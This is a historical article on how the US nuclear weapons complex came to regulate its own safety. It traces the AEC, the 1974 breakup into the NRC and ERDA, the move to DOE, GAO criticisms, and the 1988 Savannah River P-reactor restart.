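# Self-regulation of US nuclear weapons facilities since 1974

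## How the Atomic Energy Commission came to oversee its own weapons plants, 1946–1973

The United States designs, builds and dismantles its nuclear weapons at a group of government-owned sites called the weapons complex. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites and pays private contractors to run most of them. It also writes and enforces the nuclear safety rules that those contractors follow. This is called self-regulation because DOE regulates work that it is itself responsible for. Each commercial nuclear power station, by contrast, needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate agency that can fine an operator or shut a plant.

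Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made US nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC and gave commercial nuclear power its own regulator (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The weapons plants had already been exempt from licensing for twenty years, and they still are.

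### What the complex makes, and what can go wrong

Six sites recur throughout this history. Others, among them the Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the Nevada test site, belong to the complex too.

| Site | Location | Main weapons work | Contractor around 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | New Mexico | Weapon design; plutonium research | University of California |
| Hanford | Washington | Plutonium, made in reactors and separated chemically from the used fuel | General Electric |
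| Savannah River | South Carolina | Plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that raises a warhead's yield | DuPont |
| Y-12 | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Parts of enriched uranium | Union Carbide |
| Rocky Flats | Near Denver, Colorado | Plutonium cores, called pits | Dow Chemical |
| Pantex | Near Amarillo, Texas | Final assembly, and later dismantling | Mason & Hanger–Silas Mason |

Hanford and Rocky Flats stopped making weapons material and parts around the end of the Cold War, and Hanford is now mainly a cleanup site. The other four sites still do weapons work.

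Some of the dangers have no close counterpart at a power station. If too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, or in a vessel of the wrong shape, a chain reaction can start by itself. This is called a criticality accident. The burst of radiation can kill anyone within a few feet, although the material does not explode like a bomb. Two Los Alamos physicists died after such accidents in 1945 and 1946, and a chemical operator there died after another in December 1958. In June 1958, at Y-12, uranium solution ran into a 55-gallon drum that workers were using to collect water, and the reaction irradiated eight men.

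Plutonium metal can also catch fire in air, particularly as chips and shavings, and the smoke carries particles that lodge in the lungs. Rocky Flats had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969, and the first burned through the filters meant to keep plutonium from escaping outdoors. At Pantex the main worry is the conventional high explosive that surrounds a warhead's core, since a blast could scatter plutonium over a wide area without any nuclear detonation. In November 1963, more than 100,000 pounds of explosive components from dismantled weapons blew up at an AEC storage site near San Antonio. Nuclear components stored elsewhere in the building caused little contamination.

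Of these hazards, waste is the slowest to cause harm and the largest in volume. Separating plutonium leaves a hot, corrosive, highly radioactive liquid, which Hanford's operators pumped into underground steel tanks. In 1973 one tank leaked about 115,000 gallons into the soil over roughly seven weeks before staff stopped it.

### Government plants, private operators

The use of contractors goes back to the wartime Manhattan Project, when the Army hired DuPont to build and run Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The AEC kept this model, under which it owned the land, buildings and nuclear material. A company or university supplied the managers and workers, and the government reimbursed the contractor's costs.

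The AEC's contracts with plant operators bound them to its safety rules. Section 41 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made the AEC the exclusive owner of plants producing nuclear material, apart from small research facilities and licensed ones. Any company that ran a plant for the AEC had to submit the reports the AEC required, admit AEC employees as inspectors, follow the AEC's safety and security regulations, and get permission before subcontracting any of the work. Congress also set up an Inspection Division within the AEC to find out whether contractors, license holders and the AEC's own staff were complying with the law.

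A private license holder had to hold the government harmless for any damage caused by nuclear material in its possession, while a weapons contractor could expect the government to hold it harmless, because its contract covered its costs and usually included an indemnity. In 1957 Congress gave indemnities a firmer basis with the Price-Anderson Act, which allowed the AEC to sign indemnity agreements with its own contractors. The Act also covered commercial reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million and that manufacturers and utilities threatened to stop work, so the government underwrote a further $500 million per accident. Senator Clinton Anderson picked that figure more or less arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry unlimited coverage.

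The Atomic Energy Commission could take away the fee or the contract of a contractor that ran a plant badly. The contractor held no license that could be revoked, and it was unlikely to have to pay damages to neighbors. People who wanted to sue the government directly faced sovereign immunity, the rule that the federal government cannot be sued or fined unless Congress has clearly consented.

### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

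Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after almost a year of argument about who should control atomic energy. The War Department had a bill ready in the fall of 1945, and its sponsors hoped to pass it quickly, but atomic scientists objected and demanded hearings. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then led a special committee that drafted a rival bill. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984) describes the fight as largely one between civilian and military control. The supporters of civilian control won, but they conceded a Military Liaison Committee that could reach the president through the civilian heads of the armed forces.

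The government remained the only permitted owner of fissionable material and of the plants that made and used it, and a new category of secrecy, "restricted data," covered the technical knowledge. The AEC therefore had no private operators to license, and any safety regulation it carried out applied only to its own work and its contractors'.

In 1954 Congress opened the nuclear field to private companies. Walker and Wellock attribute the change mostly to Cold War rivalry. The country had no pressing need for the electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union or even Britain would be first with civilian nuclear power. Private reactors required a licensing system, so Section 101 of the 1954 Act made it unlawful for any "person" to make, own or acquire a reactor or a plant producing nuclear material without a license from the AEC.

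Several provisions together kept the government's own plants out of that system:

- The definition of "person" in section 11 took in companies, states, foreign governments and every federal agency "other than the Commission." The AEC did not need a license from itself.
- Section 91 authorized the AEC to develop and produce weapons, and section 101 began its ban with an exception for activities under section 91.
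- A contractor is a "person," so the definition alone would not have protected DuPont or Dow. Section 110 did. It freed contractors from licensing when they processed nuclear material, or built or ran a plant, under an AEC contract and "for the account of the Commission."
- Section 110 also exempted reactors that the Defense Department acquired for military purposes with the president's authorization.

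Under section 110, whether a reactor needed a license depended on who was paying. A reactor that a contractor built for the AEC needed no license, even if it was purely for research. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) gives two examples still in use, the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge and the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, neither of which has ever gone through NRC licensing.

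The exemption has remained in law. The U.S. Code's *Exclusions from license requirement* (2010) has the same text, with a credit line dated August 30, 1954, and the NRC's regulations repeat the exemption in *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* (eCFR). The Department of Energy's summary of the law, *Atomic Energy Act and Related Legislation*, cites sections 91 and 110 as the basis for keeping defense production facilities out of licensing.

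In 1954 Congress placed some outside checks on weapons production, but they concerned output. The president had to approve weapons production at least once a year and set the quantities of nuclear material. If the Defense Department thought the AEC was failing it, the Secretary of Defense could appeal to the president, whose decision was final. Nobody had a similar right to appeal on safety grounds. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the whole program, and the AEC had to keep it informed, but the committee strongly favored nuclear development and often pressed the AEC to move faster.

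On paper, the AEC did not hold its own workers to a weaker standard. Walker and Wellock report that it used the occupational radiation limits of the National Committee on Radiation Protection, a body of outside experts with no legal authority, first at its own installations and then in its rules for license holders. Enforcement differed, because a utility needed the AEC's approval before it could load fuel, whereas the AEC judged its own operations at Hanford.

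### How the AEC lost public trust

Under the 1954 Act, the AEC had to make weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from that power's hazards. Walker and Wellock, writing as NRC staff historians, judge that these duties proved incompatible within one agency and that the AEC put its military and promotional work first. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby expressed a common view at the agency when he feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

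A dispute in Michigan made the problem public. In January 1956 a group of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was not enough information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, with the application still under review, AEC Chairman Lewis Strauss told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the experts' doubts the next day. The AEC then refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the committee would keep it confidential.

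On August 2 the commissioners approved a construction permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They called the permit "conditional" because the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such terms, but said that waiting might delay a very important program. In the decision's defense, the company had agreed to run tests on the points in doubt, the AEC's regulatory staff thought the results would be favorable, and the plant still needed an operating license. Walker and Wellock write that officials found it easier to assume that science would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors, but they do not accuse the AEC of ignoring safety.

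Senator Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked his staff whether separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress settled for smaller reforms in 1957, writing the advisory committee into law, making its reports on license applications public, and requiring public hearings on reactor applications. These reforms applied to licensing, so they did not require hearings for Rocky Flats or Savannah River.

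The AEC later separated regulation from its other functions internally. In 1961 it took the regulatory staff out of the General Manager's office and put them under a Director of Regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 it moved the two staffs to different locations. But the same commissioners still oversaw both, and the weapons plants stayed under the General Manager, whose side of the agency ran production and supervised its contractors' safety.

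Public unease grew in the meantime. Fallout from weapons tests had made radiation front-page news in the late 1950s and shown how little scientists knew about low doses. As utilities ordered many more large power reactors in the 1960s, more communities took an interest in licensing. In 1971 a federal appeals court, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, ruled that the AEC was not properly carrying out the new National Environmental Policy Act. In 1972 the AEC opened long hearings on emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. Engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's safety criteria.

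By 1973 the AEC itself had stopped defending its dual role as regulator and promoter of nuclear energy. Ponangi and Lutz quote its Director of Regulation, L. Manning Muntzing, telling Congress that the time for separating the "regulatory and promotional functions is now at hand." That phrase did not cover the agency's third job, producing nuclear weapons. Both the disputes of the previous two decades and the proposed remedy concerned commercial reactors.

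### Three kinds of oversight

*Self-regulation* means that the agency that runs a facility, or pays a contractor to run it, also sets and enforces the safety rules. For example, the Department of Energy sets radiation protection standards for itself and its contractors under powers it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission.

*Advisory oversight* means review by outsiders who can inspect, report and recommend but cannot compel action. The reactor experts who examined the Michigan design in 1956 had only an advisory role, and the commissioners granted the permit despite their clear warning. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 for the weapons complex, is also advisory.

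An *independent regulator* is outside the operating agency and can bind the operator, for example by refusing a license, imposing a fine or closing a plant. The NRC has this power over the country's 94 commercial power reactors, and by law no other government agency may direct its decisions. The AEC is harder to classify. It was an outside body that could refuse a Michigan utility permission for a reactor, although it badly wanted the reactor built, but it owned the Hanford site it oversaw.

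## Why the 1974 breakup left weapons production without an outside regulator

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and divided its work between two new agencies. The NRC took over licensing. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), whose main purpose was to develop new sources of energy, took over almost everything else, including the weapons plants. Both agencies opened in January 1975.

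The NRC inherited no authority over the weapons plants because they were already exempt from licensing. Congress would have had to create that authority, as it did for a few of ERDA's other facilities. For the rest, Congress added three clauses protecting ERDA's control over its own safety and security.

### How the Act divided the AEC's work

Section 2(b) of the Act first describes an agency for energy research, then lists the AEC's "military and production activities" among its "other functions." Yet weapons production was the largest program ERDA received, measured by funding. In its report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote that the AEC programs moving to ERDA included $1,542 million for military development and production and $1,453 million for civilian energy in fiscal year 1975. Military work made up more than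 a third of ERDA's planned budget of about $4.2 billion. About 6,000 AEC employees and 85,000 contractor employees were to move with the AEC programs.

Section 104(c) gave ERDA's Administrator every function of the AEC "except as otherwise provided in this Act." Those functions included supervising contractors' safety at the weapons plants. Section 104(d) specifically transferred the AEC's weapons office, the Division of Military Application, to ERDA. Section 105(a) allowed the Administrator to issue any standards, rules and regulations he thought necessary for his work, so he could write the safety rules for plants that his own agency ran.

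The old exemption from licensing also carried over. Section 107(a) kept ERDA's nuclear work under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and section 301(h) made references to the AEC in older laws apply to whichever successor held the function. A contractor that had run a plant for the AEC without a license could therefore keep running it for ERDA without one.

In section 201(f) Congress gave the NRC "all the licensing and related regulatory functions" of the AEC. It also gave the new commissioners some protection from political pressure. The five members served five-year terms, no more than three could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act gave ERDA a single Administrator, with no fixed term and no limits on his removal.

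### The ERDA facilities that the NRC could license

Section 202 set aside the 1954 exemption for four kinds of ERDA facility:

- Demonstration fast breeder reactors, if they formed part of an electric utility's system or served to show that the design was suitable for commercial use.
- Other new demonstration reactors that ERDA used in either of those ways.
- Facilities used mainly to receive and store high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities.
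- Facilities authorized expressly for long-term storage of high-level waste that ERDA itself generated, unless they were for research and development.

Congress did not add to this list until 1998, when it included any plant making reactor fuel from plutonium under a government contract.

The reactors were included for a commercial reason. The Senate Committee on Government Operations explained that it had extended licensing to certain ERDA facilities whose purpose would lead to commercial use. Regulators would then see new technology earlier than the AEC's licensing staff had, and could license the commercial versions faster. A Savannah River reactor that made plutonium for warheads did not qualify, however hazardous it was, because its purpose would not lead to commercial use.

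The fourth item on the list is different because most of the government's own high-level waste came from making plutonium for weapons. The Nixon administration's original bill would have had the regulator license only future facilities for commercial waste. The Senate committee widened this to any future facility for long-term disposal of high-level waste, and the final Act kept ERDA's own waste under NRC licensing. Congress was therefore willing to accept outside regulation of one part of the weapons complex. But the clause applied only to facilities authorized for long-term storage, which did not include Hanford's existing tanks.

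Congress also protected ERDA's authority over its remaining facilities. Sections 203, 204 and 205 set up the NRC's offices for reactors, nuclear materials and research, and each contains a clause preserving ERDA's functions:

| Clause | ERDA functions that the NRC's new powers did not limit |
|---|---|
| 203(c) | Safe operation of all facilities within ERDA's jurisdiction |
| 204(c) | Safeguarding of nuclear materials, high-level waste and nuclear facilities, which means protecting them from theft and sabotage |
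| 205(d) | Safety of all activities within ERDA's jurisdiction |

The last clause was the broadest, since it also applied to section 201, the source of the NRC's licensing power. None of the three clauses mentions weapons, and they covered all of ERDA's work, including research reactors with no military purpose. But they make it hard to argue that Congress overlooked the plants ERDA would run.

Section 205(c) also required ERDA to provide information and physical access that would help the NRC acquire the expertise it needed for licensing. NRC staff could thus visit an ERDA laboratory to learn about reactor safety, but the provision gave them no power to order changes there.

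The new rules on public disclosure also dealt mainly with licensed plants. Section 208 required the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on abnormal occurrences, defined as unplanned events the NRC judged significant for public health or safety. The NRC also had to publish the basic facts of each event within 15 days of learning of it. The Senate Committee on Government Operations described this duty as concerning licensed facilities, although the wording also covered those "otherwise regulated" under the 1954 Act. ERDA had to send the president an annual report for submission to Congress and keep the relevant congressional committees informed of all its activities, but the Act set no deadline for telling people near Rocky Flats about an accident.

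### The reasons given at the time

Energy supply was the main reason for creating ERDA. In 1971 Nixon had proposed a Department of Natural Resources that would set policy and provide funds for the AEC's research and development. The AEC would otherwise have stayed intact, both making weapons and regulating commercial reactors. In June 1973 he proposed instead to merge the AEC's laboratories and production work into a new energy agency and to leave licensing with a separate commission. The Senate Committee on Government Operations attributed the change to the growing importance of energy research and to an effort to make the best use of the AEC's facilities.

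The energy shortage then worsened, and speed became a priority. In a televised address on November 7, 1973, Nixon asked Congress to consider ERDA separately from his more controversial plan for a natural resources department. The committee noted that oil imports had grown by a third in the previous year, and said ERDA's primary mission was to make the country capable of energy self-sufficiency as early as 1984. The planners wanted the AEC's scientists and laboratories for this work, and the weapons plants belonged to the same organization. Keeping the laboratories and plants together was the simplest course, though the committee did not put it that way.

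The second reason was distrust of the AEC as a regulator of commercial reactors. The committee acknowledged the growing criticism of the agency's dual role and described its regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees. In fiscal year 1974, the AEC spent $54 million on regulation and about six times as much on civilian reactor development.

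The president's advisers explained the bill in the same way. The file on it, the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), includes a memorandum of October 10, 1974, from the Office of Management and Budget, which listed three main purposes:

- to bring federal energy research together
- to separate nuclear promotion and development from safety regulation
- to create a council to coordinate energy policy

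The memorandum called the second of these "a reform long sought by many groups." The Defense Department had no objection to the bill.

A draft of President Ford's signing statement, also in the White House file, said ERDA would carry on the AEC's design, development and fabrication of weapons, but it limited the NRC to licensing and regulating "the nuclear industry." The draft justified an independent regulator by the highly technical nature of nuclear facilities and the special hazards of nuclear fuels. Both reasons applied equally to Hanford and Savannah River, but the draft did not explain why those plants should be treated differently.

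Much of the concern about bomb material was also about private industry. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected power companies to begin using plutonium as fuel, and wanted the new NRC to protect it from terrorists. An internal AEC study had found the safeguards on private stocks "entirely inadequate." General Edward Giller, head of the AEC's weapons programs, told the committee that sometime after 1980 the private sector would hold more plutonium than the government, even counting the plutonium in weapons. If that forecast had come true, most of the country's plutonium would have been under the NRC's authority.

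Neither the committee's justification for the new regulator nor the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum gives the most obvious explanations for leaving the weapons plants without an outside regulator, which are secrecy and the need to keep up production. The closest statement on secrecy is the committee's remark that ERDA would do its defense work "under the same conditions of security and in much the same manner" as the AEC. That remark expresses an intention to carry on as before, but it does not explain why inspectors with security clearances could not have worked for a different agency.

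There was also a practical case for leaving the weapons plants out, although the committee did not make it. The new commission was about to begin work with some 1,900 employees. The number of reactor licenses was doubling every two or three years, and the AEC projected that the country's 43 power reactors would grow to 1,000 by 2000. The commission therefore had little capacity to take on a network of old plants with unfamiliar processes. This was a better reason for a delay than for a permanent exemption, though, and Congress could have provided more staff.

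It is unclear whether anyone proposed that the NRC regulate the weapons plants. The committee mentioned no such proposal in its list of main changes to the bill or its summary of the hearings, though a witness could have raised the idea without the committee including it in the summary. The committee did hear from people responsible for weapons, since Giller and Donald Cotter, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, both testified on March 13, 1974. Environmental and citizens' groups told the committee that they feared ERDA would be biased toward nuclear power, and they wanted the new commission to have adequate regulatory power. The committee responded by strengthening safety research and giving citizens' groups more access to technical information in licensing cases.

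The weapons plants were already exempt under existing law in 1974, so nobody had to argue for an exemption, and anyone who wanted to end it would have had to persuade Congress to pass a new provision. Few people had a reason to try, because members of Congress were in a hurry to deal with the energy shortage and the AEC's critics were concentrating on commercial reactors.

### A safety official inside ERDA

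The Senate Committee on Government Operations recognized that most of ERDA's nuclear work would have no outside regulator. It relied instead on an official within the agency, the Assistant Administrator for Environment and Safety, who was to have "an inspection and audit function which reaches throughout ERDA" and to make sure that the agency set and enforced proper safety standards. The committee considered this role especially important for noncommercial nuclear work, because the new commission would have no licensing jurisdiction over that work.

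The committee expected the official to watch for radioactive emissions from test reactors, leaks of high-level waste from storage, theft of nuclear material and sabotage. It explicitly included the materials and facilities "used in the weapons program." The committee wrote this in June 1974, about a year after the large leak at Hanford, and clearly knew about the hazards at weapons sites.

The Act gave this official far less than the committee described. Section 102(d) required only that one of ERDA's six Assistant Administrators be responsible for "environment and safety." It did not mention inspections or audits. Under section 102(h), the Administrator decided each Assistant Administrator's functions, so he could enlarge or reduce the safety role.

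The safety official and the Assistant Administrator for National Security, who was in charge of weapons, both answered to the Administrator. The Administrator was responsible for production as well as safety, and the Act gave the safety official no power to overrule him. The committee had wanted to end a similar arrangement for commercial reactors. In its favor, the arrangement required Senate confirmation of the safety official and gave that official the same rank as the Assistant Administrator for National Security. An inside official also had easier access to secret work than an outsider would have had.

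### The study of moving weapons work to the Defense Department

One interpretation of the 1974 Act is that Congress debated who should manage weapons production but not who should regulate it. The first part is well supported. In section 307(b), Congress ordered ERDA's Administrator to review, with the Secretary of Defense, whether to transfer the agency's military functions to the Defense Department or another federal agency. The Administrator had one year from taking office to report to the president, who would pass the report to Congress.

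Other provisions dealt with the old dispute between civilian and military control. The Senate committee wanted a civilian in charge of ERDA and proposed to bar anyone who had been a commissioned officer on active duty in the previous five years. The House-Senate conference committee reduced this to two years. The Act also required the Director of Military Application to be a serving general or admiral. As in 1946, a civilian would control the program and the armed forces would hold a senior post in it.

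Congress considered safety oversight briefly and accepted self-regulation, so the second part of the interpretation goes too far. The Senate Committee on Government Operations considered how ERDA would oversee safety at the weapons plants and chose an internal inspector, knowing that the NRC would have no authority there. The three protective clauses in the Act also show that its drafters had thought about where the NRC's powers should end. But the committee's account contains no sign that Congress weighed an outside regulator as an alternative.

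ERDA issued the study under section 307(b) in January 1976 as report ERDA-97, *Funding and Management Alternatives for ERDA Military Application and Restricted Data Functions*. As the title indicates, Congress had asked about funding and management, and the study did not reopen the issue of outside regulation. The answer mattered for the balance between civilian and military control, but it would not by itself have ended self-regulation. If the plants had moved to the Defense Department, that department would have become responsible for both production and safety, unless Congress had also given an outside body authority over them by law.

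In May 1976 President Ford told Congress he had decided to leave the weapons work with ERDA. The decision kept the program in a civilian agency and left its safety arrangements unchanged.

### The transfer to the Department of Energy in 1977

ERDA lasted less than three years. In section 109 of the 1974 Act that created the agency, Congress asked the president to recommend by June 1975 whether to set up a department of energy and natural resources. President Jimmy Carter took up the idea of a single energy department soon after he entered office. On August 4, 1977, he signed the Department of Energy Organization Act, which abolished ERDA and transferred its functions to a Secretary of Energy.

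The Department of Energy opened on October 1, 1977. Its first secretary, James Schlesinger, had been chairman of the AEC and Secretary of Defense. He took over the weapons plants and their contracts from ERDA, along with its power to set safety rules for the plants. An assistant secretary ran the weapons program under him.

Congress created an independent regulator within the Department of Energy, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversaw matters such as wholesale electricity rates and interstate natural gas but had no authority over nuclear safety. The NRC remained a separate agency, and Congress did not extend its licensing power to the weapons plants. The department was therefore responsible both for delivering warheads to the armed forces and for deciding whether the plants that made them were safe enough to run.

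## What failed under self-regulation, 1975–1988

By the end of 1988, all the government's reactors for making plutonium and tritium were idle, mainly because of safety problems. Reviewers inside and outside DOE had been describing the causes since 1981. The most persistent was the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

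### How DOE supervised its contractors

DOE set out its safety requirements in orders, internal directives that bound contractors through their contracts. According to GAO's *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1981), three parts of the department shared the job of making sure that contractors followed them:

- An Assistant Secretary at headquarters wrote policies and standards and gave technical advice, but had no authority over the other two groups.
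- Program offices, such as the one for defense, were responsible for carrying out the policies. They delegated nearly all of this work to the field.
- Eight operations offices, including those at Savannah River, Albuquerque and Richland (for Hanford), supervised the contractors. Each had its own safety staff, who reported to the office's manager.

The manager was responsible for both the site's output and its safety, so an inspector who wanted to stop a production line had to persuade someone who needed it to keep running. The headquarters safety official had no production targets but could only advise. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) points out that this official was also in charge of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the naval oil reserves and planning for energy emergencies.

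DOE was also responsible for ordinary workplace hazards, such as unguarded machinery and blocked fire exits, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects for in private industry. In 1974 OSHA agreed that the AEC had its own legal authority over its contractors' workers, and DOE inherited the arrangement.

Some contractors also had a financial reason to favor output. At Rocky Flats, Rockwell International could earn an award fee, a bonus that depended on how DOE graded its work. In June 1989 a new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, ordered that at least 51 percent of such fees depend on safety, health and environmental performance, which implies that this performance had counted for less before. Fees cannot explain every failure, because DuPont ran Savannah River for its costs plus one dollar, and the site's reactors drew the most serious criticism of the 1980s.

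### How hazards went uncorrected

GAO traced several hazards from discovery to correction. On June 9, 1980, a worker at Rocky Flats noticed a badly installed filter on a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material through built-in gloves. He told his supervisor. Managers shut the box down and required respirators in the area only after a check three days later found contamination around it. The worker complained to DOE that his supervisor had left the hazard alone to avoid disrupting production. DOE's local office did not investigate the charge. It replied 23 days later that it could not substantiate the charge and that safety was the contractor's responsibility.

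In August 1980 another complaint alleged that workers at certain Rocky Flats glove boxes routinely breathed contaminated air. DOE already had a copy of a contractor's investigation that recorded at least 14 incidents of contaminated air in that work area. DOE replied that the equipment and procedures were adequate despite some deficiencies, and did not mention the incidents. GAO found similar treatment of complaints at almost every site it reviewed.

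Hazards that DOE's own inspectors found could last even longer. In November 1978 they found that several alarms at a Hanford waste plant were switched off or silenced. The alarms were meant to warn staff of radioactive water before it flooded nearby work areas. The inspectors told the contractor but issued no formal citation and set no deadline. They found alarms out of action again in January and April 1979. By November contaminated water had leaked out of its enclosure unnoticed, and the contractor did not act until February 1980.

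In three years, Hanford's DOE safety staff carried out several hundred informal walk-throughs but only 14 OSHA-type inspections. After many of the walk-throughs, they gave the contractor a handwritten list of violations and left the corrections to the company. An OSHA inspector would have posted a citation where workers could see it and set a date for the repair, and would have had to return to check if the violation was serious.

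DOE argued that its safety record was good, and GAO agreed about injuries and radiation exposures. DOE's records showed relatively few workers hurt or exposed above its limits. But a low injury rate is weak evidence about the chance of a rare, severe accident. For releases outside the plants, DOE relied heavily on its contractors' measurements, which it did not always verify.

### The warnings of 1981 to 1987

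The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 prompted DOE to set up a task force to examine itself. The task force had five officials, supported by 26 consultants, contractor employees and other DOE staff. GAO's *DOE's Safety and Health Oversight Program at Nuclear Facilities Could Be Strengthened* (1983) reports that the Under Secretary narrowed the inquiry from all nuclear facilities to reactors. In March 1981 the task force reported that some of DOE's reactor standards were lower than the commercial industry's and that DOE relied too heavily on its contractors for independent assurance of safety. DOE adopted an action plan that May.

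GAO's first broad review followed in August 1981, at the request of Representative Patricia Schroeder of Colorado. It covered worker protection, emergency planning, the design of older plants and the monitoring of radioactive releases. GAO found that DOE had not analyzed the safety of many older facilities, and that some of DOE's completed analyses missed existing hazards. GAO recommended that DOE's safety office report directly to the Under Secretary and take control of the safety staff in the field.

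GAO thought that outside regulation would be the surest way to increase independence and public confidence, but that secrecy and problems of access to weapons plants made it impractical for the time being. Instead of proposing an independent regulator, it suggested that Congress consider requiring the NRC to examine a selection of DOE facilities and report within a year.

DOE rejected even this, arguing that GAO had misunderstood its approach, that the NRC lacked expertise in production reactors, and that a review would cost too much (GAO 1982). The objection about expertise was reasonable, since the NRC's staff worked mainly on power reactors of different designs. But DOE officials had admitted to GAO that their own safety staff lacked technical expertise.

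GAO's follow-up review found that by 1983 DOE was answering workers' complaints better, had clarified who was responsible in an emergency and was giving safety analyses higher priority. DOE still had no uniform way of handling violations, and its headquarters safety office still had no authority over the field. In September 1985 DOE created an Assistant Secretary for Environment, Safety and Health, who reported to the Under Secretary. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted a reviewer who called the previous safety office "a toothless watchdog."

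DOE then cited the new office as a reason for refusing outside review. In June 1986 GAO reported on the safety analyses for eight defense facilities, which are meant to show that a plant is safe to run. DOE had not approved some of them, and others barely compared the plant with its design criteria. GAO again asked for independent reviewers. DOE replied that another level of oversight "would not provide any additional assurances of the safe operations of DOE facilities." J. Dexter Peach, the GAO official who presented much of this work to Congress, found this hard to understand because DOE had itself called in outsiders when it was worried about particular reactors (Peach 1987, *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense Complex*). DOE acted on part of the criticism, and by September 1987 it had told GAO that every existing high-hazard facility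 had an approved analysis.

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 led Secretary of Energy John Herrington to ask the National Academies to assess 11 of DOE's larger reactors. The Academies' reviewers were the outsiders Peach had in mind. The National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987) covered the four reactors that made weapons material. The study committee, whose members knew commercial and naval reactors, read DOE's orders, audits, incident reports and safety analyses and visited the sites.

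The committee concluded that neither DOE nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors would behave in a severe accident, or whether the safety systems could cope with one. It could not rule out such an accident, according to a news brief in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage* (1988) reports that the committee also found that DOE had not set clear safety guidelines, had skimped on upgrades and had neglected to review its contractors' work, and that about 200 reactor incidents remained unexplained.

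DOE officials accepted many of the criticisms this time. DOE lowered the permitted power of the Savannah River reactors to about half of their design limit because of doubts about the emergency cooling system. Herrington also appointed an Advisory Committee on Nuclear Facility Safety under John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC. GAO judged that the committee was not independent because it was an extension of DOE's own safety program.

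### The P-reactor restart of August 1988

Peach (1988), in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.*, set out what happened almost hour by hour. DOE had shut the P-reactor down in April 1988 to check its earthquake supports. DOE expected the work to take two weeks, but the work took four months. The core already contained about 70 percent of the tritium it was to produce, and tritium decays into helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so hinders a chain reaction. No Savannah River reactor had restarted after so long a shutdown with so much tritium in its core. Before approving the restart, DOE's field office checked that the earthquake work was complete but did not examine the core.

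A DuPont engineer calculated how far operators would have to withdraw the control rods, which absorb neutrons, before the chain reaction sustained itself. Nobody reviewed his figures. On August 7 operators withdrew the rods past the point he had predicted, but the reaction did not yet sustain itself. It became self-sustaining at about noon, with the rods much farther out.

Engineers express such a gap in dollars and cents, the units of reactivity, which measures how close a reactor is to sustaining a steady power level. A normal, safe increase in power takes a few cents. The gap on August 7 was about $4. If that much reactivity had suddenly entered the core, power would have risen too fast for anyone to prevent serious damage. The gap was one and a half times the largest ever seen at Savannah River, and almost three times the unexplained gap that would have forced a commercial reactor to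 shut down.

The shift supervisor and the engineer briefly discussed the discrepancy, and the startup continued. By the next morning the reactor was at 90 percent of its permitted power. Then xenon, a neutron-absorbing product of the nuclear reaction, built up in the core and power began to fall. The operators withdrew more rods but could not keep pace, and shut the reactor down at about 5 a.m. on August 9.

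DOE allowed a second start the same day. A DuPont physicist had concluded that the engineer had forgotten the helium-3, and DOE's field office accepted this without checking his analysis or speaking to him. The head of the field office's safety branch later told GAO that his group had neither the expertise nor the resources to verify it. The helium accounted for only about half of the gap. The original calculation had also omitted three control rods and used a wrong estimate of the effect of material left over from earlier operation. On August 10, with the reactor running again, power rose slightly without warning. An operator corrected it at once, and DOE's field office learned of it the next day from DuPont's daily report.

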